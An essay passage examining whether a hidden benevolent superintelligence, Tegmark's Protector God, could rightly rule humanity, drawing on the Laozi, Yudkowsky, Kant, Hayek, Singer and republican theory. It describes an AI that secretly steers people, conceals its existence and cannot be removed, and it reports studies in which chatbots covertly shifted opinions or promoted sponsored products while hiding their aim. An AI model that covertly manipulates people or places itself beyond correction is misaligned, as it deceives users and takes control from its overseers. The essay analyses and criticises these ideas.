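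The Protector God lets some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would reveal that the AI exists. Tegmark compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know about German submarine attacks but stop only some of them. The codebreakers kept their secret to win a war, whereas the Protector God keeps its secret because "perceived freedom" makes people happier overall. If a child dies of a disease that the AI could have cured, her parents lose her so that everyone else can keep feeling independent. The AI may also hold back human technology so that nobody can detect it, which takes away some of the control that people believe they have.

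### A gift of $250 and a gift of a million

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* uses an example to examine what real control would be. An extremely powerful AI foresees that you will earn $999,750 without its help. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves, and you go on to earn the rest.

Two imaginary speakers argue about how much of this was your own doing. One judges by who contributed the money, and says you made 99.975% of it while the AI contributed 0.025%. The other, a critic of the AI, replies that the AI would have given you the full million if you had done nothing. The critic concludes that your attempt to steer your own future was an illusion, because you were going to end up with $1,000,000 either way.

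The bookkeeper objects that the AI has already gone, so if you stopped working now, you would have only $250. The critic answers with Newcomb's Problem, in which a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box treat the predictor's action as depending on their own decision. By the same reasoning, if you were going to be idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given you more. Readers who reject this reasoning can change the story so that the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up whatever you are short. The critic's complaint still applies, even though the AI no longer needs to predict anything.

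Suppose another AI gives everyone $1,000,000, whatever they do. You still earn your $999,750, so you finish with $1,999,750. The critic thinks this gift interferes with your life less even though it is 4,000 times as large, and the bookkeeper finds that absurd.

The critic's reason is counterfactual dependence, which means that an outcome depends on your choice if a different choice would have changed it. If you earn *w* dollars, the first AI leaves you with *w* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, while the second leaves you with *w* + $1,000,000.

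| You earn | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Nothing you earn below a million changes your total under the top-up, while every dollar you earn adds to it under the flat gift. A welfare benefit that falls by a dollar for each dollar of wages works like the top-up, and people who receive one often complain that there is no point in taking a part-time job.

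The bookkeeper then raises a harder case, in which the AI gives you the same million because it wants you to end up with *exactly* $1,999,750. The gift and the total are the same as before, but if you had earned less, the AI would have given you more. The critic agrees that this AI has constrained you more than the one with the flat gift. The bookkeeper finds that "a bit scary", because a helper would now have to worry about the exact reasoning behind each gift as well as the gift itself. The critic replies that sometimes only the result matters; he would not care who cured cancer, for example. But he does care how his own life comes to be the way it is, and he thinks a friendly AI ought to respect that.

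A reader who commented on the post suggested a simpler standard based on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This seems better because a designer can publish a policy on gifts even if nobody can follow the AI's thoughts. Another reader pointed out that although the top-up fixes your total, you still decide how to spend your days. You can have a career and receive a small gift, or live idly and receive a fortune.

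### When the people would be right

Suppose some villagers dig a canal while a hidden AI is ready to dig it if they fail. They succeed, so the AI does nothing. The villagers did dig the canal themselves, even though there would have been one anyway, so the people's remark can be true even if the result didn't depend on them. The villagers would be wrong only if they added that their fields would have stayed dry without their work.

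If the AI had secretly loosened the soil or sent the foreman a dream about the best route, the people's claim that "we did it ourselves" would be partly false. The claim would be even more misleading if the AI had secretly made them want a canal, much as the ruler in chapter 3 of the *Laozi* shapes what his people want.

The villagers cannot tell these cases apart, because they see only one canal and never learn what would have happened if they had been lazy. Their sincere belief that they did it themselves is therefore no evidence that they did. Yudkowsky thinks the difference matters even to people who never discover it. He wants to steer his own life, not just believe that he does, as he would want a love affair with a person rather than a convincing puppet. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments how two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun.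 Yudkowsky replied that he was describing what is worth having, and that a puppet is worth less than a person even to someone it fools. A reader who thinks only experiences matter can reject this, but would then have little objection to the Protector God except the suffering it allows.

### Rules instead of favours

*Free to Optimize* identifies two ways help can harm people. It can break the link between their choices and what happens to them, and it can make them stop trying because they expect someone to rescue them. Some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, for example, never do much. A superintelligence could avoid the second harm by lying about how reliable its help was, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people would still be wrong about their own lives.

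Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for people to use them to shape their own futures, and no further intervention. People would pray to anything that resembled a god, but they do not pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity has no exceptions. He got the idea from judges who follow precedent. He had thought they did so only out of respect for the past, until he learned that it makes the law predictable and so lets people plan. One of his readers made the same point about welfare, preferring fixed payments under fixed conditions to an official who decides whether the money would make a claimant lazy.

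This explains why the good superintelligence Yudkowsky described in his debate with Robin Hanson would be as silent as the laws of nature. People could learn the rules, and what they then built would depend on their own efforts. A commenter worried that rules good enough to improve life would be so complicated that people would in effect live under an alien mind. Yudkowsky answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. That answer is fair if simple rules are good enough, but he admits that modern law already fails his test because nobody can know all of it.

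Some of the Protector God's work could follow a stable, public rule, such as one that no nuclear missile will ever leave its silo. It is harder to imagine such a rule for an intervention like giving Hitler a stroke.

### Principles that nobody may know

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies, under which actions that affect other people's rights are unjust if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity calls this test hypothetical, since the policy only has to be able to survive an announcement and nobody has to announce it. If I have to hide my plan because the people it affects would otherwise resist, I am treating them as objects to work on, without relying on their agreement.

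John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that principles of justice must meet a publicity condition. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) traces this idea back through Rawls to Kant and defends a version for morality in general, which requires moral rules to be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify themselves to one another. Rawls's "full" publicity condition, the subject of *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), goes further by requiring that citizens have access to the philosopher's own reasons for the principles.

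The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed, arguing that it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that knows the true theory and lets everyone else believe a simpler one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. If results are what matter, and an act would have worse results done openly than secretly, then secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right. For example, a doctor who quietly bends a rule for one patient may do only good, but announcing it may lead many others to do the same less carefully.

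This is a reasonable defence of the doctor, whose colleagues can still examine the patient. It is less convincing for a permanent hidden ruler, because the secrecy also stops people from discovering when the results are worse than the ruler thinks.

A policy can pass Kant's test and still be unjust, as Qin's openly harsh laws were. Kant noted that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything, and a superintelligence that nobody could resist would have that kind of power.

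### What defenders of nudges say

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that governments "nudge" people by changing how choices are presented without forbidding any of them. A school canteen can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol its staff in a savings plan that they are free to leave. Defenders of nudging usually argue that the canteen has to put some food at eye level anyway.

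Thaler and Sunstein accept Rawls's publicity principle. Policy Options quotes them as saying that a government that breaks it "treats its citizens as tools for its own manipulation". They also object to some kinds of influence because nobody can see or monitor them. Their critics reply that nudges exploit habits of mind that work best when people are unaware of them, so publicity would undermine nudges. But in most experiments, default options kept working after people learned about them, although nearly all of these studies tested online choices with little at stake.

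Publicity may also protect people less than it seems to. De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that noticing a nudge and being able to resist it are only weakly connected. For example, a pupil who dislikes apples will walk past them without wondering why they are at eye level, while another might know why they were put there and still take one.

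According to *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, people can work out who is behind a transparent nudge, what it is for and how it works. A curious pupil could do this in the canteen. The defence of nudging does not extend to the Protector God, because people living under it could not work out any of these things and could not opt out.

### Announcing the sage's policies

The sage-ruler could announce many of his policies without weakening them. If he told people that he would take less grain and start no wars, they would probably be pleased and plan accordingly. If he announced that he would no longer honour the worthy, ambitious people could stop competing for honours. Announcing that he keeps treasures out of sight is riskier, because it may make people want to see them, though canteens that keep cakes out of sight face the same risk and seem to manage it.

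The policies in the second half of chapter 3 would fail if the ruler announced them. If he told people that he was keeping them from knowledge, they would learn that there was something to know, and telling them that he was weakening their wills would give them a reason to be stubborn. If the sage of chapter 66 explained that he speaks humbly in order to be above the people, his humility would seem insincere.

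None of this advice was strictly secret, because people wrote it down and copied it, though mostly for the ruling class. The methods were therefore openly available to those who might use them but largely unknown to the people they would be used on, which is close to what Williams had in mind.

An AI could compromise between secrecy and full publicity by publishing a policy of preventing nuclear accidents, keeping quiet while it acts, and reporting each case afterwards. Police forces already admit that they use undercover officers without naming them. Many people would probably accept a similar arrangement with an AI. The Protector God could not do this and remain a Protector God, because even a general announcement would end people's doubts about whether it exists.

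### Whether people notice an AI's influence

In experiments, people mostly do not notice when much weaker systems steer them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Researchers did this deliberately in the experiments below.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues tested writing assistants with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an AI that suggested phrases in favour of testing. The opinions of those who had the AI ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the opinions of those who wrote unaided. Reading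 the same arguments as a list shifted opinions less. The AI's suggestions had an effect even on the roughly 30% who accepted none of them.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Their opinions also moved towards the AI's. Most people who saw biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the AI had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. The study did not test whether the effect lasts, and it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models.

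Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than like persuasion. That is close to what the people say in chapter 17. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an AI stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. This is still real work, so the result understandably feels like their own, even though the AI chose the starting points.

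In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book. They randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no bias.

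| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made too small a difference to rule out chance. Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the group. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The sponsored books were chosen at random and were presumably no worse than the rest, so people had little to regret, and the small drop doesn't show that they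 endorsed the influence. People might react differently to a chatbot that steered them towards bad loans.

Political persuasion was easier to weaken. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, it rose by 13.1. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, it rose by 6.3.

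Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, even without the label. They were much like the people in chapter 17, who know they have a ruler but not what he is doing. Learning the AI's aim helped them, but learning that there was an AI did not. The study cannot show which part of the notice worked, and the effect might fade as people get used to such notices. It also used issues on which people had been easy to persuade. The warnings in the writing experiment failed completely, so it is too early to say that disclosing an AI's aim generally protects people.

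Suspicion also weakens good influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed a chatbot to remain truthful while trying to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. People's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who had first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party argued more, and their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

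### "It wasn't me"

People can also lose track of their own judgement even when an AI has no hidden aim. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. To protect privacy, they used AI models to rate how far Claude might, in each conversation, distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or make decisions for them that should reflect their own values.

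Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that a distortion had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

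In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. This counts against judging a hidden helper by how content people are. Flattery may be part of the reason. The Transmitter reports a study of 11 AI models in which people often described the flattering ones as "objective" or "fair".

The low percentages are probably underestimates, because the researchers saw only single conversations and many people who regret following an AI's advice never come back to say so. The ratings also involve judgement, though over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of severity of a human's. The data come from one company's assistant, so other assistants may do better or worse.

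Some users had the AI write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could say this because they knew the AI had written the messages. Someone given an idea by the Protector God in a dream would have no way of finding out where it came from.

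## Whether a ruler who knows more should still hold back

A hidden ruler's help can work perfectly and still leave people mistaken about their own lives. A more common worry is that the help will fail because the ruler knows too little. The king in chapter 57 of the *Laozi* makes his people poorer with his prohibitions, which he presumably would not have issued if he had foreseen the result. A superintelligence would foresee far more than a king, so arguments for restraint that depend on the ruler's ignorance may not apply to it.

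### Knowledge that no planner has

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known modern argument for restraint based on a ruler's ignorance. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he responded to economists such as Oskar Lange, who thought a central board could run an economy by setting prices and adjusting them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts soon go out of date, and statistics omit them by grouping things that differ in location or quality.

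Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know the cause. They do this without being ordered to, much as the people in chapter 57 correct themselves.

Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably reach the same result as the market. If scattered knowledge were the only problem, enough sensors and computers might solve it. His followers therefore stress that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act freely. Boettke and Giguère's *Markets and Machines* describes prices as the product of buying and selling, so an algorithm has nothing to collect beforehand. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which people came to want partly because it existed. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched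 it in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record.

The Walkman is good evidence against planning by survey, but weaker evidence against planning by a superintelligence, which might have had Morita's idea itself. Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and a planner could have noticed that too. But he also risked his own company's money on a guess. If he had been wrong, Sony would have lost some of it and everyone else could have carried on as before.

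### Would AI change this?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns know-how that used to stay in people's heads into records anyone can copy, and it lets one decision-maker consider much more at once. The Mrs. Fields cookie chain had a simple version in the 1980s, when its head office used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

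Their model compares a headquarters with *N* local managers. Headquarters can properly attend to only *K* of the shops. Coordination makes effort *λ* times as valuable, and a manager working alone can get a share *α* of the usual value. If local know-how can move to headquarters, and the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

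With 100 shops and an *α* of one half, a headquarters that can attend to ten shops needs coordination to make effort about 15 times as valuable, while one that can attend to all of them needs it to be only about 1.5 times as valuable. AI raises *K*, the number of shops a headquarters can attend to. But if the know-how cannot move, local ownership does better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that unusual personal preferences may always be hard to learn.

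Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters has know-how too. AI could give the owner of one restaurant the forecasting skills of a large chain, so she might not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about whole economies. Davidson (2024) gives a good reason for that doubt in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*. Planning inside a firm works only because there are market prices outside it. The cookie chain, for example, could plan its baking because it knew what flour cost.

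Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudging, thinks AI will often lack the data it needs. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes his main example, in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did only slightly better than chance. Newer models might do better, but Sunstein argues that much of what shapes a life never enters the data. He concedes that AI may still give accurate probability ranges, which are enough for many purposes. For example, a government can vaccinate children without knowing which of them would have caught measles.

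Other economists say the debate is about more than prediction. Kiesling, in *AI and Economic Calculation*, argues that prices reflect what people are willing to give up, which a machine cannot work out without prices. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning but worries that people would misreport what they know and manipulate whatever the planner measured. Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) does not yet give its simulated planners a common discovery problem, which Hayek's followers care about most.

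Hayek's argument is probably strongest where people are still finding out what they want or what is possible. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) similarly attributes to him the view that central planners could manage standard operations but struggled when technology was uncertain. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, in which an AI company uses Hayek to argue against centralised AI, still exempts chess and mathematics, where intelligence alone is enough. Preventing disease and famine falls somewhere in between. Designing a vaccine is mostly science, but persuading a particular village to take it requires local knowledge.

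The argument also doesn't establish that people left alone will do well. The economist Samuel Bowles, quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, accepts much of what Hayek said about prices but notes that people who treat prices as information can also produce bubbles and crashes. Hayek did not think ignorance ruled out basic relief. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy.

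### Predictions that come true because someone acts on them

Schwitzgebel argues in *Humble Superintelligence* that a superintelligence that could predict everyone else might still fail to predict its equals. But this limit applies to exact prediction. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves but can safely predict losing. Similarly, a superintelligence might be sure that a vaccine would stop an epidemic, yet have no idea how its rivals would react if it seized a port to deliver the vaccine. This uncertainty gives it a strong reason to avoid provoking them, but not to withhold the vaccine.

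*A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025) raises a problem that would affect even a lone ruler. Predictive software often helps bring about what it predicts. When Netflix recommends the film *Emma*, it is predicting that you will watch the film if it is recommended to you. When software predicts crime in a neighbourhood, police go there and find crime partly because that is where they are looking.

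Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, and greater power makes it worse. The more a ruler can shape people's lives, the less its accurate predictions show that it understood them. Suppose a ruler predicts that a boy will become a thief, has him watched and keeps him out of good jobs. If the boy then steals, the ruler will record a correct prediction, even though its own treatment of him may have led to the theft.

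D'Ambrosio also draws on chapter 2 of the *Laozi*, in which recognising some things as good makes others not good. A ruler who promotes one thing will tend to neglect the rest. D'Ambrosio retells a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter sweets whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she started making him drink more water. A cleverer parent would have foreseen this, but a clever child would then have looked for another way to get more sweets.

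Other parts of the critique are less convincing. D'Ambrosio objects that every AI must treat the world as a mathematical problem, but this is little evidence of how often its predictions will be wrong. The *Laozi* also makes predictions, including that people will prosper if the ruler does nothing. D'Ambrosio acknowledges this and calls such predictions paradoxical because they are about giving up control. But a ruler deciding whether to act would still have to compare the likely results of acting and not acting.

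The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour. D'Ambrosio suggests keeping it uncertain, which is a good practical idea because an AI that was never sure it had understood people would always have a reason to listen when they objected.

### When being right nine times in ten is not enough

A well-informed ruler may still have good reason to do nothing. Suppose an intervention has a 0.9 probability of being right. If it is right, people gain 1 unit of whatever matters to them, and if it is wrong, they lose 20. Its expected value, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

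0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

Doing nothing counts as 0, so the ruler should do nothing, even though the intervention would very probably have helped. In general, an intervention that gains *G* if right and loses *L* if wrong has an expected value of 0 when the probability of being right is *L*/(*G* + *L*). Here that probability is 20/21, or about 95%.

| Change to the example | Expected value | Probability needed to break even |
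|---|---|---|
| None | −1.1 | 95% |
| The ruler is right 99% of the time | +0.79 | 95% |
| The ruler can undo most of the damage, so a mistake costs 5 | +0.4 | 83% |
| The ruler first tries it in one of 100 equal districts | +0.88 | 17% |
| Doing nothing would be a disaster, so success gains 10 | +7 | 67% |

Greater knowledge makes the intervention worthwhile if the ruler is right as often as it thinks it is. A ruler that was 99% confident but right only 93% of the time would lose 0.47 on average. D'Ambrosio's point about predictions matters here because a ruler that helps its own predictions come true may never discover that it is overconfident.

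The trial helps more than the extra knowledge does. If the result in one district reliably shows whether the intervention works, the loss from a mistake is 0.2 instead of 20. To do as well without a trial, the ruler would need to be right about 99.4% of the time. But some actions can't be tested this way. A self-spreading organism released in one district may not stay there. The Cosmos Institute argues similarly that an entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own capital, while a society that abolishes market prices may be unable to restore them.

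Repetition helps only if people can recover from the mistakes. A ruler that is right 99% of the time and intervenes every month for ten years can expect a total gain of about 95. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 120 interventions will go wrong. People can bear a loss of 20 given those gains. But if a single failure could destroy the society, the later gains might never arrive, and the average would be a poor guide. The mistakes may also not be independent, since a ruler with one false belief could repeat the same error every month.

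The last row of the table matters most for the duty to help. The gain from intervening depends on what would have happened otherwise, so by the same calculation, a ruler should leave a tolerable situation alone but may have to act in a famine. Doing nothing counts as zero only because the other outcomes are measured from it, and it can still leave many people dead.

### The duty to rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He thinks it makes no difference how far away the child is, or whether other people could also help.

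The usual objection is that this principle is too demanding, because there is always another child to save and a person who followed it would have to give away nearly everything. A superintelligence would have much less of an excuse. It could perhaps prevent a disease with very little sacrifice, it would know about the victims, and often nobody else would be able to help them. If it held back anyway, it would be answerable for the deaths much as the person who walks past the pond is. Anyone who doubts that an AI can have duties can blame the people who designed it to stand by.

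Letting a child drown can be very bad even if, as some philosophers think, letting someone die is less bad than killing them. Nozick's minimal state would not force a passer-by to rescue the child, but the passer-by may still do wrong by not helping, even if no government is entitled to force him.

The *Laozi* seems at first to support the passer-by. Chapter 5 says that heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, and that the sage treats the people the same way. Straw dogs were ritual figures that, according to the *Zhuangzi*, people wrapped in embroidered cloth before a ceremony and trampled on afterwards. On the harshest reading, this means the sage does not care whether the child drowns.

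The old commentators read the line more gently. Wang Bi took it to mean that heaven and earth leave things to order themselves, without acting on their behalf. In Heshang Gong's commentary, heaven and earth give life to things without expecting anything in return. D'Ambrosio connects the line with the book's criticism of fixed ideals and takes it to mean that the sage does not act for the sake of "humaneness". A person can pull a child out of a pond without thinking about humaneness. The Confucian Mengzi used a similar case, a child about to fall into a well, and called the alarm anyone would feel the beginning of *ren*, the same "humaneness" that chapter 5 denies to the sage. The chapter may therefore be rejecting a Confucian virtue rather than rescue itself.

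Chapter 27 is much closer to Singer. It describes a sage who is always good at rescuing people and so abandons no one. Heshang Gong's commentary explains that the sage teaches people in order to save their lives. Wang Bi requires less of the ruler. His sage sets up no standards for sorting the worthy from the unworthy, so nobody is rejected. A ruler could meet that condition without rescuing anyone. But the chapter's verb, *jiu*, is an ordinary word for rescuing or helping, and the ruler in chapter 3 makes sure that people's bellies are full. Anyone citing the *Laozi* in support of an AI that let people starve would have to rely on the harshest reading of chapter 5 and explain away chapters 3 and 27.

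### Which harms should the AI allow?

Defenders of restraint can answer Singer by appealing to autonomy, since people want to run their own lives. Autonomy is a good reason to let adults knowingly risk or accept harm to themselves, so an AI could let a climber attempt a dangerous mountain or a patient refuse treatment. But it doesn't justify letting a child drown or letting malaria kill people who would gladly take a cure. The AI can respect people's autonomy by offering the cure openly and accepting refusals, though it would still have to decide what to do when parents refuse on behalf of a child.

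Autonomy can also belong to institutions. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) develops a "Hayekian objection to nudges", using market prices and science as examples of order that no central agency directs. Applied strictly, the objection would have the AI withhold a cure it already had and let patients die while scientists slowly worked towards it themselves. Scientists may well value making the discovery, but the delay would harm the patients, most of whom would surely prefer the cure.

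According to the argument from dependence, the AI should allow smaller harms that people can survive and learn from. If it refilled every empty granary, farmers might stop storing grain, and a single failure of the AI could then starve them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised decisions could give people less reason to develop their own skills. The AI might therefore let a farmer lose part of a crop he had stored carelessly, but it should not let his village starve, because people cannot learn from a harm that kills them. Some kinds of help, such as vaccinating a child, do not make people less capable. In most other cases the AI could reduce the danger by training doctors and keeping reserves in local hands, so the risk of dependence is mostly a reason to help in a different way.

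People also disagree about what is good for them. An AI that took this seriously would allow conditions that only some people regard as harms. Some deaf people, for example, do not think of deafness as something to cure, and some people would not want medicine to abolish ageing. An AI could offer treatments in such cases without pressing anyone to use them. Hardly anyone defends smallpox or starvation, so such disagreement gives an AI little reason to allow those.

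People may agree that famine is terrible and still disagree about who may stop it. Acemoglu (2023) points out that a lack of information did not cause the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information, and used it to take as much grain as he could. To prevent such a famine, an AI would probably have to override the government causing it, since waiting for that government's consent would let the famine continue. A defender of restraint could reasonably fear that overriding it would start a war or make the AI used to overruling governments. Those fears would remain even if the AI knew exactly where the grain was and who was starving.

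## What could keep an unseen ruler to its restraint

An AI strong enough to stop a government from starving its people could also stop that government from doing anything else. People who want the AI to hold back the rest of the time need a reason to expect that it will. Early Chinese writers and European liberals had the same worry about kings, and their remedies mostly relied on a king being one man, whom enough angry people can defeat.

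### Warnings, audits and constitutions

The *Laozi* relies on both self-cultivation and fear to restrain the ruler. In chapter 10 he is asked whether he can make his breath as soft as an infant's, and chapter 59 recommends moderation as the way to hold a state for long. The warnings are clearest in chapters 72 to 75. When people stop fearing the ruler's authority, something worse will follow, so he should not crowd them in their homes or squeeze their livelihoods. Heaven's net has wide meshes, yet nothing slips through it. Threatening people with death is useless once they stop fearing it, which happens when their rulers live too well.

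*Explorations in Authority in the Daodejing* interprets the text as allowing for resistance. People whose rulers take too much may resist and then revolt. A successful revolt restores some balance, but a failed one can lead to despotism. The article also quotes a version of chapter 20 in which anyone whom others fear must also fear them.

The *Laozi*'s warnings depend heavily on the ruler and the people fearing each other, and a superintelligence might have no reason to fear the people. A king could be killed in his sleep, and his soldiers might side with their hungry relatives. An AI that controlled the weapons and needed nobody to carry them could impoverish people at no risk to itself. Self-cultivation applies better to an AI, because developers can shape its dispositions more directly than a tutor can shape a prince's. An AI with few desires may therefore be easier to produce than a sage.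 But if the training failed, people might have no way to remove the AI.

Han Fei's checks apply to ministers, who must match their results to their words. The ruler decides the laws and when to change them. In Randall Peerenboom's summary, quoted in the same article, law is "what pleases the ruler". An AI in the ruler's place would therefore be free to do as it liked. Han Fei's method makes more sense with the AI as the minister. People could record what a system undertook to do, compare that with what happened, and withdraw its powers if the two differed. This works as long as people can judge the results themselves and still control the rewards and punishments.

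Liberals restrain rulers with public law, divided powers and removal from office, devices they share with republicanism, an older tradition that goes back to Rome. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the tradition's usual demands, including a constitution, limited terms of office, laws that also bind the lawmakers, and citizens who keep watch and complain. These safeguards don't depend on the ruler being good. The early Han had almost none of them, which is why Emperor Wu could change course so easily.

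### A master who never interferes

Republican theorists define freedom as non-domination, so they count unchecked power over someone as a loss of freedom even if nobody ever uses it. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he got better at guessing his master's moods. Many people find this conclusion absurd. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to present-day AI, adds that the slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit the master, who then controls him without doing anything.

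Another example, from the current *Republicanism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to the *Laozi*. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but it rarely governs them. The colonists revolt and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. Someone who measured freedom only by counting interferences would have to conclude that the colonists had become less free. The empire would do fairly well by the standard of chapter 17, since the colonists knew they had rulers but rarely noticed them doing anything. A republican would still say that the colonists had a master under the empire.

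Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extends the argument to superintelligence. He begins with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that computers in control of the world might, if we were lucky, "keep us as pets". In roughly the form that Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, gives it, the argument runs:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
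3. Something dominates us if it can interfere in our choices and we have no control over whether it does.
4. A superintelligence, however friendly, could interfere in this way.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

None of these premises depends on how often the AI interferes, so an AI that has left people alone for a thousand years still dominates them if it could start interfering tomorrow.

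Secrecy complicates the argument, because mastery is bad partly because people flatter the master and fear his moods. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow notes that the test relies on people usually having an accurate sense of their relationships. People who had never heard of Tegmark's Protector God would not flatter or fear it, so they could pass the test while it had complete power over them. A republican must then hold that hidden power is bad in itself, which is hard to prove to anyone who does not already share that intuition.

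### Replies to the republican objection

Some philosophers think that non-domination is only another name for secure non-interference. In their view, if an AI is certain to leave people alone, there is nothing left to worry about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that it matters how people become secure. Old books of advice for princes tried to improve the ruler's character, whereas republicans try to reduce his power over others. Much of the *Laozi* is advice for princes in this sense. A plan that relies entirely on training an AI to be kind has the same weakness, because it leaves the AI's power over people intact.

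Sparrow considers an AI that would never want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were *unable* to act against them. The two Guodian versions of chapter 64 differ in much the same way, since in one the sage does not dare to act and in the other he cannot.

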